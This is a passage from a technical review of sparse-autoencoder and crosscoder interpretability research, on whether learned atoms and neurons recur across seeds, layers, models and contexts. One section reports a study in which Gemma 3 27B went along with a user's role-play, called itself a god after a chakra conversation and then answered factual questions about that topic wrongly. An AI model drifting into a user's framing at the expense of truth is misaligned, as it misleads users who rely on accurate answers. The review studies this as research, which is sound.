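| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium dictionary, separate latents took over most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" from the general latent. In the largest dictionary, the general latent covered all its words again, and the specific latents remained. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, so the general latent's recovery is a surprising success for the theory.

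Peng and colleagues explain it with *molecules*, learned atoms that mix several true ones. Suppose the true atoms are pet, cat and dog. An SAE with one dictionary entry learns a blend of all three, and its latent is active on every pet. With two entries, it learns pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, so no single latent is active on every pet. With three, it can separate the true atoms. On this account, Leask and colleagues' atom for Einstein would be a molecule that a larger SAE could break up.

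However, the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the small SAEs the same $k$ as the largest ones. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This is consistent with Leask and colleagues' dictionaries, which used only about 42 to 44 active latents on average whether they had 3,072 entries or 98,304. Enlarging a dictionary without allowing more active latents may therefore not bring the lost parents back.

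### Do persistent atoms have to be real ones?

The threshold of 0.7 is especially lenient for this theory. The molecule halfway between "pet" and "cat" has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for the true atom "pet" in a larger dictionary. The blend of all three has a similarity of 0.82 with "pet". A latent could therefore count as persisting even if it had changed as the theory predicts. Matching by activation is a useful check, because a latent for cats and a latent for all pets activate differently. With a required activation correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted from 4,096 entries upwards, so the lenient similarity threshold doesn't explain most of the result.

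Persistence alone can't show that the postulate is true. Almost any method that learns from data finds common patterns before rare ones, and it could find the same common patterns each time even if the model had no smallest units. In the paper's simulations, where atoms did exist and the SAE had the right sparsity, 92–99% of latents persisted at a stricter threshold of 0.8. Persistence was much lower for the embeddings. The embeddings may contain noise, the SAEs may have the wrong sparsity, or some of what the embeddings represent may not consist of atoms.

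The choice of models also limits the conclusion. Peng and colleagues used embeddings, which represent finished passages so that they can be compared. The seed studies used activations inside models that generate text, where each vector represents a token partway through a computation. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test.

Their results are consistent with Paulo and Belrose's measurements. Both found that the shared fraction falls as dictionaries grow, and the 54.5% for Gemini at 32,768 entries is not far from the 42% for Pythia. They interpret the decline differently. Paulo and Belrose wrote that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, which is true of the percentages, but the *number* of shared Gemini atoms rose from 470 to 17,856 over the same range of dictionary sizes, as the recovery principle would predict. The atoms that persisted also tended to be more common,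 and Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that unstable atoms were rarer.

The disagreement is about the atoms that don't return. Peng and colleagues think these are mostly molecules or rare atoms at the edge of what the dictionary can hold, in which case a larger SAE with suitable sparsity should make them repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest they are arbitrary choices of axes within a shared region, in which case no dictionary size would make them repeatable. Peng and colleagues compared seeds only up to 32,768 entries, although they used the atoms of one SAE with 131,072 entries as stand-ins for the true ones. Retraining that SAE with another seed would directly test whether those stand-ins are any more repeatable.

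## Do the same neurons or atoms appear in other layers and models?

Comparing two language models is harder than comparing two SAEs trained on the same model, because three questions have to be answered separately: whether both models represent the same feature, whether each has a matching unit for it, and whether a name given to one unit also fits the other. For example, one model might have a single neuron for French text while another spreads the same information over forty neurons. Both represent the feature, but the second model has no single neuron that matches the first model's French neuron.

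Even when two units match, a name that fits one may not fit the other. Suppose 1% of tokens are French and another 1% are Italian. A neuron that is active on exactly the French tokens has a correlation of 0.70 with a neuron that is active on exactly the French and Italian tokens. That would count as a good match in most of this research, but the name "French text" would be wrong for half of the second neuron's activations.

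### Why indices don't carry over

The order of the neurons in an MLP layer is arbitrary. If someone swaps neurons 17 and 400, along with all the weights into and out of them, the model computes exactly what it did before. In symbols, if $P$ is a matrix that reorders a list and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, then

$$W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x) = (W_{out}P^T)\,\sigma(PW_{in}x),$$

because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. Two models that start from different random weights therefore have no reason to put a French neuron in the same place. (A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so there the same index is a reasonable first guess.)

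Atoms are also hard to match across separately trained models, because the models have different coordinates, and often different numbers of them. Researchers can't compare these atoms by cosine similarity, so they correlate the atoms' activations on the same text. Atoms from different layers of one model can at least be compared by direction, because all the layers add to the same residual stream.

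### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, chose the most favourable conditions they could. They compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starts. Using 100 million tokens, they correlated each neuron $i$ in one model with every neuron $j$ in each of the other four. The best of many thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation $\bar\rho$ found after randomly rotating each layer of the other model:

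$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big).$$

They called a neuron universal if this score was above 0.5, while admitting that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or just over 1%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 Small.

The universal neurons were usually easy to name, and many fell into families. In the most common family, each neuron responded to a particular word or part of a word. Others responded to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it.

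Some neurons are easier to describe by their effects on the model's prediction. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Another hardly favours any token but makes the prediction less certain. Neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens become common after the middle of the network, then are replaced near the end by neurons that suppress such sets. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five GPT-2 Medium models and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, so the same types of neuron can appear at similar depths in different models even when most individual neurons don't recur.

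The low percentages are evidence against neurons as shared units, but not against shared features. Two models could represent the same features but combine them differently in their neurons. This would also explain why Bricken and colleagues found closer matches for atoms than for neurons.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that over 80% of universal neurons remain universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly worsens the models' predictions. It again used five GPT-2 models, so it doesn't settle whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow, a question Gurnee and colleagues left open.

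### Matching SAEs between models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a looser kind of similarity. They asked whether the atoms of two models have a similar arrangement, even if the models use different coordinates. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Pair each latent in one SAE with the most correlated latent in the other.
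2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to things like punctuation, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents share a partner.
3. Compare the atoms in the remaining pairs using measures that rotation doesn't affect.

SVCCA finds linear combinations of coordinates in the two models' spaces that correlate strongly. RSA measures whether atoms close together in one model are also close together in the other. Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. The two sets of atoms were therefore largely similar up to a linear transformation, but the distances between atoms agreed only weakly.

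These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, typically about 20%, and requiring a shared top token favours pairs that agree. The random pairings show that the matching matters, but they provide no information about the latents the filters removed.

In another control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia-70M with SAEs for a randomised copy of it. The similarity was very low, which makes it less likely that their main result only reflects patterns in the text. Only 1% of pairs survived the filters, but that is not far below the 2–4% that survived for ordinary models when they trained the SAEs themselves. They also compared only models with the same tokenizer, many of them from the same family.

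### One dictionary for several layers

A *crosscoder* avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers or models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at Anthropic. If $x^m$ is the activation vector in layer or model $m$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_e^m x^m + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^m = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^m + b^m .$$

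Each entry has a single latent $f_i$ but a separate atom $d_i^m$ for each layer or model. Training minimises

$$\sum_m \Big( \|\hat{x}^m - x^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \|d_i^m\|\, f_i(x) \Big) .$$

The atoms can have any length here, and the length of $d_i^m$ shows how much the entry contributes to rebuilding $m$.

Under this approach, two layers share a feature if it is active on the same inputs in both, even if its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. Most entries were strongest in one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually. Their directions were more stable than expected by chance but still changed substantially, even across layers where the entry remained strong. A vector named in one layer may therefore track the same feature poorly several layers later.

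But some of the agreement is built into the crosscoder, because each entry has only one latent, whose activations are by definition identical across layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether the latents depended on several layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of models such as Gemma 2 2B, set the input from one layer at a time to zero, and measured how much each latent changed. They divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest one. The result is 8 if every layer matters equally and 1 if only one layer matters.

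The average was about 2, whereas the same calculation using atom lengths gave more than 7. A typical entry therefore helped rebuild nearly all the layers but took its information from one or two. This means evenly spread atom lengths are poor evidence that several layers build a feature together. The feature may still have been present in the other layers, because the residual stream carries information forward and the encoder may need to read it only once.

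Demou and colleagues then hid random layers from the encoder during training and forced the weights for different layers to share structure. This roughly doubled the average score and produced 3 to 13 times as many latents that a language model judged to have a coherent meaning. Part of the rise in score is expected, since hiding layers penalises latents that depend on just one layer. The increase in latents with coherent meanings is better evidence that the changes helped.

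### When a latent looks exclusive to one model

Crosscoders can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each entry has one atom per model, and the relative lengths of the two atoms separated the entries into three clear groups: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive entries. Those exclusive to the fine-tuned model might be features it learned during fine-tuning, but their exclusivity alone doesn't establish this.

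Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can create such entries for features that both models have. One way is by shrinking one model's version of an atom to zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and $\lambda = 0.2$. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$, leaving 0.9 and 0, so the entry looks exclusive to the chat model.

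The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two entries, one with an atom only for the base model and one with an atom only for the chat model. The penalty adds up the lengths of the atoms, so it is the same for the two entries as for one shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive entries whose atoms pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both problems, they took an entry's contribution to the chat model and calculated which multiple of it best fitted the base model's activations:

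$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{chat} - x^{base}\big\|^2 .$$

They divided this by the equivalent number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They also calculated separate ratios for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, which show whether splitting or shrinking is the cause.

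In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 entries that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this test. When Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, most of the exclusive entries passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, and it limits how many entries can be active, so splitting a feature in two uses one more of the allowed entries.

The exclusive BatchTopK entries also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 entries that looked most exclusive into halves, added each half separately to the base model's activations, and fed the results into the later layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. The exclusive entries included one for questions about the model's own feelings and one for false statements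 by the user. But the researchers could not tell whether such a feature was new or had existed in the base model and become active on different inputs.

### How a shared dictionary favours sharing

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, described a bias in the opposite direction, towards shared entries. Suppose an entry reduces the error by 5 in each model that uses it and adds 2 to the penalty for each. An entry shared by two models improves the total by 6, and an exclusive one by 3. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, as it is in practice, training will favour shared entries. An exclusive entry can make up the difference by being active more often, which pushes training towards exclusive entries that combine unrelated features.

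When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two Claude models, dictionary entries exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to be polysemantic. The number of shared entries therefore depends on dictionary size and the form of the penalty as well as on the models. When they reserved some entries for shared features and gave those entries a smaller penalty, most of the exclusive entries had one clear meaning.

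A better test of sharing is to compute each model's latents without using the other models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, each with about a billion parameters. Because the models used different tokenizers, the tokens were first aligned to cover the same stretches of text. Each model had its own encoder and atoms, but each dictionary entry was meant to represent the same feature in all four. About half the time, training selected the active entries using all four models jointly. The rest of the time, it selected them using one randomly chosen model and applied that selection to all four.

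When dictionary entries were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Correlations between models were 1.8 times as high for its latents as for the best matches between separate SAEs. SPARC, an earlier method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when entries were selected jointly for the models, but lower ones when they were selected separately. Joint selection makes the latents active together regardless of what they represent.

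The results for separate selection are good evidence that the four models represent many of the same features, since each model's activations must contain enough information to compute the latents. They are weaker evidence that the models already had matching units, because the dictionary was also trained to rebuild one model's activations from another's latents, which could have created the match. Shared descriptions scored about as well as descriptions for separate SAEs, but Ognev and colleagues compared only descriptions that passed a test of clarity.

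*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for an SAE trained on activations that small adapters had mapped into a common space. For the same input, two models typically shared about 24 of their 32 strongest latents. This also held for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. But some of the overlap could come from latents that are active on almost any text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text accounted for 56–91% of the similarity between items until the researchers gave rare latents more weight.

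### Languages inside one model

Comparing a latent's activity across languages is a test that doesn't require aligning two models. If a latent stands for negation in all contexts, it should be active on negation in French as well as in English. A latent for French should be inactive on English, so its inactivity there isn't a counterexample.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of latent in Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, they measured the share of tokens on which it was active in each of 15 languages. They kept latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one language. They called a latent language-specific if its activation rate in one language was more than twice its rate in any other.

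Only 540 of about two million latents met these conditions. Only very common latents could meet them, so the count leaves out any latent for a particular French word or idiom. Suppressing the 540 made the model worse at predicting text in the corresponding language, with relatively little effect on other languages, so they contribute to the model's predictions as well as detecting the language.

The language-specific latents were mostly in the middle and late layers, as were latents shared by two to eight languages. Latents shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues took this as support for the view that a model converts text into a language-independent representation, works with it, and converts the result back into a particular language. The pattern fits that view, but a latent active on over a tenth of tokens may respond to something as simple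 as punctuation. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* provides stronger evidence for shared meanings, reporting latents that are active on both a foreign term and its English counterpart.

Andrylie and colleagues found that language-specific neurons were distributed across layers in much the same way as language-specific latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) describes a shift from language-specific to shared neurons during the training of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. The language-specific latents in two Gemma 2 models were also concentrated in the middle and late layers. However, those SAEs had learned mainly from English text, so the number of latents found for each language may depend on the SAE's training data as well as on the model.

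Some names from the Llama study would be misleading in another language. The automatic description of one latent mentions numbers, dates, conjunctions and punctuation in formal writing, but not English, even though the latent is specific to English by the study's criteria. A researcher who trusted the description would expect the latent to respond to dates and punctuation in French too, but it was active less than half as often in every other language tested as in English.

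## Does a neuron or atom mean the same thing in every context?

A name for a neuron or atom can be accurate in one context and wrong in another, even when the model, layer and dictionary stay the same. The unit may need two names because it responds to one feature in news stories and another in recipes. A feature's direction may also change with context, so that French lies along one direction in contracts and another in chats about football. Or the feature may have no single direction, as with the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

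### One unit with several meanings

If a unit has several meanings, the strength of its activation might show which one applies. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, not hidden units of an MLP. They used texts that people had sorted into classes, such as world, sports, business or technology news. Each coordinate's values within a class roughly followed a bell curve. If the curves for different classes are far enough apart, a researcher can name a range of values instead of the whole coordinate.

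With the three arrows in a plane, a reading on the first axis only sometimes identifies the feature. A reading of 1 means French, but −0.5 could mean either code or recipes.

Haider and colleagues defined a coordinate's range for a class as $[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its values on that class. They picked the 30–50% of coordinates with the largest average activations on the class and set each to zero, either always or only when its value fell inside the range. Ideally, the model would then fail on the target class and still recognise the others. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

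| Model and texts | Target class, always zero | Target class, range only | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Ranges work well in GPT-2 but poorly in Llama, where removing one class's range still destroys most of the accuracy on the others. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2, but not Llama, to sort these classes, which may have separated GPT-2's curves. On a set of texts labelled by emotion, 42% of the pairwise comparisons between classes in Llama showed an overlap above 75%, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal overlap" in the paper's abstract.

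Because the ranges are wide, they are likely to overlap. If two classes have equally wide bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one contains about 93% of the other's values. When the means are three standard deviations apart, it still contains 31%. Even a range that excludes every other listed class may include classes that nobody listed. For example, a range that separates business news from sports news might also contain French poetry.

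SAE latents may have the same problem. Haider and colleagues report that masking a range of a latent's values also caused less collateral damage than masking the latent entirely. This is consistent with the Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues, whose weak activations were mostly on non-Arabic text. A latent's name may need to include the activation strengths at which the name applies.

### When the context shifts the activations

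If a feature moves between contexts, a probe trained in one context should fail in another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, tested this with short stories about three objects and four relations. In one story, a boot is manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, and a radio and a chair each have four countries of their own. To answer questions about the story, a model must track which country belongs to which object and relation. Each country has two index numbers, one for its object and one for its relation, based on the order in which the story introduces them. For example, "Jordan" has object index 1 and relation index 2.

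Dai and colleagues wrote 1,000 such stories in each of five contexts (countries, cities, jobs, objects and personal relationships) and trained a linear probe to predict the two numbers from the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct at layer 15. With a handful of directions, the probe was nearly perfect within its own context. It still reached an $R^2$ of around 0.8 when they deleted or reordered some of the facts in the stories. The scores varied so much between contexts that they thought it unlikely that all contexts share a single projection.

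They then corrected the activations before applying the probe. For object $e$ and relation $r$, the correction from context 2 to context 1 is the difference between the average activations:

$$\Delta^{(e,r)} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_1^{(e,r)}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_2^{(e,r)}\big].$$

They added this *translation vector*, which raised the scores, and concluded that the contexts differ by a consistent shift. But each pair of indices has its own vector, so applying the correction requires already knowing the answer that the probe is supposed to find. Adding the vector makes the average activation for each pair exactly match its average in context 1, regardless of what the two contexts originally had in common.

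For example, suppose relations 1 and 2 give probe readings of 1 and 2 in stories about countries, but 4 and 3 in stories about cities. The order is reversed, so the probe's direction means something different in the two contexts. Separate corrections of −3 for relation 1 and −1 for relation 2 still restore the right readings, but a single correction of −2 for both gives 2 and 1, which is wrong.

Dai and colleagues recognised that the vectors might contain index information, so they tried decoding the vectors alone. For some pairs of contexts, this did worse than using the uncorrected activations, so leakage may not fully explain the vectors' success. A linear map fitted to turn one context's activations into the other's, with no separate version for each pair of indices, did worse than the translation vectors. This is what one would expect if the vectors work partly because they contain the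 answer. A fairer test would use one vector for all twelve pairs of indices.

If a common shift explained the whole result, the difference between relation 1 and relation 2 would point in the same direction in both contexts, and only the starting point would have moved. An SAE latent could still activate on the wrong text or stay off on the right text, because its threshold is fixed and the shift might push its input above or below that threshold. This is a milder problem than a change of direction, since the atom could keep the same name.

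### A direction that flips during a conversation

A shift of this kind can't explain the results in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). These Google DeepMind researchers looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear classifier on the activation at that word.

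When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model went along, an early version of the classifier scored false answers as more factual than true ones. Its direction seemed to track the expected answer instead of the truth. The researchers therefore trained the classifier on both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that its direction had to work in both.

They then replayed longer conversations and measured the margin between right and wrong answers. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the activations for the true and false answers to a question, and the classifier's score is $w \cdot h + b$, the margin for that question is

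$$(w \cdot h^+ + b) - (w \cdot h^- + b) = w \cdot (h^+ - h^-).$$

In one conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin by which true answers looked more factual than false ones stayed roughly the same for general science questions, but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

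The context could not have caused the wrong order by adding the same shift to every activation, because that shift would cancel in this formula. It also could not have simply reversed the factuality direction, because that would have reversed the order for the science questions too. At the same point in the same conversation, the direction gave the right order for the science questions and the wrong order for another topic.

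One explanation is that "factual" was the wrong name for the direction. It might represent what the current speaker would stand by, which usually agrees with the facts. When two characters in a script argued about whether they were conscious, the margin flipped back and forth with the speaker. It changed much less after a science-fiction story, which is openly made up. Lampinen and colleagues likewise think the model is playing a role and has not changed what it knows. If this explanation is right, the direction could keep one meaning throughout, but the researchers had to test it outside ordinary conversations to discover that the name was wrong.

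The model's answers changed along with the margins. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero after that conversation, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. A new probe trained inside the conversation might show whether the feature representing the truth about chakras had moved to another direction or no longer existed to be named.

The researchers found another direction, at the token before the answer, that normally made the model more likely to say yes when they steered with it. After the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to say no, but it worked as usual after the consciousness conversation. Steering that works in one long conversation therefore may not work in another. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

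Lampinen and colleagues see this as a challenge for SAEs, whose users usually assume that an atom keeps its meaning throughout a text. However, their experiments used directions found with labelled examples, not SAE atoms. Running the same conversations through an SAE would show whether atoms with names like "false statement" also flip.

### Features that don't fit on a line

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Many apparent examples are several simpler features combined. A place on a map needs two numbers, but latitude and longitude can vary independently, so they can be treated as two features. Dog breeds may also take up several dimensions, but a dog has only one breed, so each breed can be a feature that excludes the rest. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible*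 if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it in either of these ways.

A circle is irreducible because its horizontal and vertical coordinates are not independent (if one is 1, the other must be 0) and both are non-zero at most points. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, starting with Monday at $(1, 0)$, then Tuesday is at $(0.62, 0.78)$ and Sunday is at $(0.62, -0.78)$. The horizontal axis can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and no other single axis can show the order of the week. The circle as a whole is useful because moving two days ahead always means turning by about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day.

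Engels and colleagues found such circles with ordinary SAEs. They grouped atoms with high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and inspected the resulting shapes. They found days of the week and months in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that these models use the circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

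The grouping is necessary because an SAE tends to spread a circle over many atoms. Three atoms at equal angles could rebuild the circle, but usually with two active at once, so the sparsity penalty favours learning more atoms and using one at a time. If points lie all around the circle and each uses the nearest of $n$ evenly spaced atoms, the average squared error is about

$$\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

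of the squared radius. With 7 atoms, this is roughly 6.5%, with 20 it is 0.8%, and with 60 it is 0.09%. A larger dictionary can therefore keep adding atoms, each covering a smaller arc, without ever reaching a smallest unit. For a surface, where the feature varies in two ways at once, matching the precision of 20 atoms on a circle would take about 400.

Researchers call such curves and surfaces *manifolds*. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can capture one. A small group of atoms can span the space that contains the manifold, like the three atoms above, or many atoms can act as landmarks along it, whose shape can be recovered by joining neighbouring landmarks. Landmarks are easier to name individually ("Tuesday"), but their names don't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. A spanning group has a clear name only as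 a whole, because each atom in it acts as a coordinate axis.

Hindupur and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that the choice of SAE also affects which feature shapes it can find. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active only for activations on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a feature cleanly only if such a boundary separates inputs with the feature from those without it. No such boundary can isolate a feature that occupies the middle of an axis, with others at both ends. The activation ranges of Haider and colleagues include features like this.

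A TopK SAE keeps only the latents with the largest values, and doubling the length of a centred activation vector usually leaves the same ones active. TopK therefore separates features by angle, and it would have difficulty separating two that share a direction and differ only in strength. It also uses the same number of latents for every input, which in effect assumes that all features need equally many dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested how much worse an SAE performs when the data break its assumptions. Retraining the same type of SAE with another seed would not reveal such a failure, because every run would share it.

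### Is the week really a circle?

The weekday circle may be less of a problem for atoms than it first appeared. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether the points between the days mean anything. If the circle represents time continuously, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something like midnight. Engels and colleagues had found some evidence for this, as phrases such as "early morning" moved a day's position on the circle slightly towards the previous day.

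Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences giving a clock time and a day, but the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the circle.

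Greater uncertainty about the day, in sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," moved activations towards the centre of the circle, not around it. When researchers pushed an early-layer activation around the circle at a steady speed, the later layers changed slowly near each day and quickly between days.

This looks more like seven separate states that happen to form a ring, and seven atoms would be enough to name them. Some of the step-like response came from the output scores of the weekday names, though a weaker pattern remained without them. Weekdays are also an easy case for this conclusion because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues didn't test features such as colour, which vary continuously and could still need infinitely many atoms.

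Their last experiment tests the effect of context more fairly than the story experiment did. They collected almost 50,000 short excerpts from web text, each ending in a day of the week, and replaced that day with each of the other six. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Subtracting the average of an excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23, so context mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it. The same average is subtracted from all seven versions, so it can't indicate which day a version contains.

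### What would one global list cost?

A defender of a single dictionary can explain all these findings by making the dictionary larger. If each context needs its own atoms, the larger dictionary can include every local dictionary and activate only the atoms relevant to the current context. It can then reconstruct every activation as well as the local dictionaries do, without activating more atoms. Good reconstruction by local dictionaries therefore can't rule out a global one.

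The defence requires the SAE to distinguish contexts from the activation alone. If the same vector represented French in a letter and a recipe in a cookbook, any encoder would activate the same atoms for both. But neurons for particular languages and kinds of document show that models represent a good deal about context, so this may seldom be a serious obstacle.

The greater cost is in names. Suppose a model has 10,000 features and 100 kinds of context:

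| What changes with context | Atoms needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 |
| Each context adds one shift to all activations | 10,100 |
| 500 features have a different direction in each context | 59,500 |
| Every feature has a different direction in each context | 1,000,000 |

If context mostly shifts activations, as in the weekday experiment, one extra atom per context can represent the shift, and the other atoms keep their names. If context changes directions, the list of atoms grows much faster, with entries such as "French in contracts" and "French in football chats". The dictionary doesn't record that these are the same feature, so someone has to add that information by comparing what the atoms do or by grouping them as Engels and colleagues did.

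Atoms specific to one context activate less often than general ones, so they need more text to train and test. When Gerasimov and colleagues retrained their SAEs, the atoms that rarely activated were the least likely to reappear. The atoms for "the" in physics that Bricken and colleagues found may be an early sign that dictionaries grow by repeating one feature for different contexts, but nobody has measured how much of a large dictionary consists of such repeats.

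A dictionary of named atoms also seems to conflict with *holism*, the view that an expression has its meaning only through its relations to other expressions. Grindrod and colleagues had earlier argued that language models fit this view. On their account, a word's coordinates mean nothing alone, and two models capture its meaning in the same way to the extent that it has the same neighbours in both. SAEs instead suggest that the meaning of "king" is built from parts such as masculine, royal and leader. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) replies that holism still holds as long as the features are countable.

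His question is about what words mean, and an atom could keep the same name in every context whichever view is right. But absorption does make a latent's correct description depend on which other latents are in the dictionary.

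## Can features be named locally, without one dictionary for all contexts?

Javidnia proposed defining a feature as a family of local vectors, so that the definition itself connects "French in contracts" to "French in football chats". Each cluster of contexts has its own small coordinate system, and rules for translating between the systems link the vectors in a family. The first of two papers from March 2026 measures how well such local systems fit together in a language model. The second searches for families of vectors that stay consistent when translated between systems.

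### Charts and transports

The terms come from geometry, but a road atlas illustrates the idea well. Each page has its own grid, and a town near the edge of one page also appears on the next under a different grid reference. To follow a road across pages, a reader needs a rule for converting one page's references into the next page's.

Javidnia built an atlas for layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as follows:

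1. Collect about 200,000 activation vectors from encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code.
2. Sort them into 128 clusters of similar vectors. Each cluster is a *chart*.
3. In each chart, take the 32 PCA directions with the most variance as axes, so an activation has 32 local coordinates instead of 3,072.
4. Link two neighbouring charts if at least 256 activations lie near their border, meaning that these two charts have the nearest and second-nearest centres.
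5. Using the border activations, fit a linear map that predicts the coordinates in one chart from those in the other, and keep only its rotation. This rotation is the *transport*.

For example, French might have coordinates $(1, 0)$ in a chart for contracts and $(0.6, 0.8)$ in a chart for football chats. The two vectors would represent the same feature if the transport between the charts turned the first into the second.

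A chart is a cluster of single-token activations, so it doesn't have to match what people would call a context. For example, one chart might contain legal text and another commas. Neither paper describes the text in any chart, so it is hard to say what kind of context dependence they measure.

### Three obstacles to combining local descriptions

Javidnia measured three "obstructions", which are ways in which the local descriptions could fail to add up to a global one.

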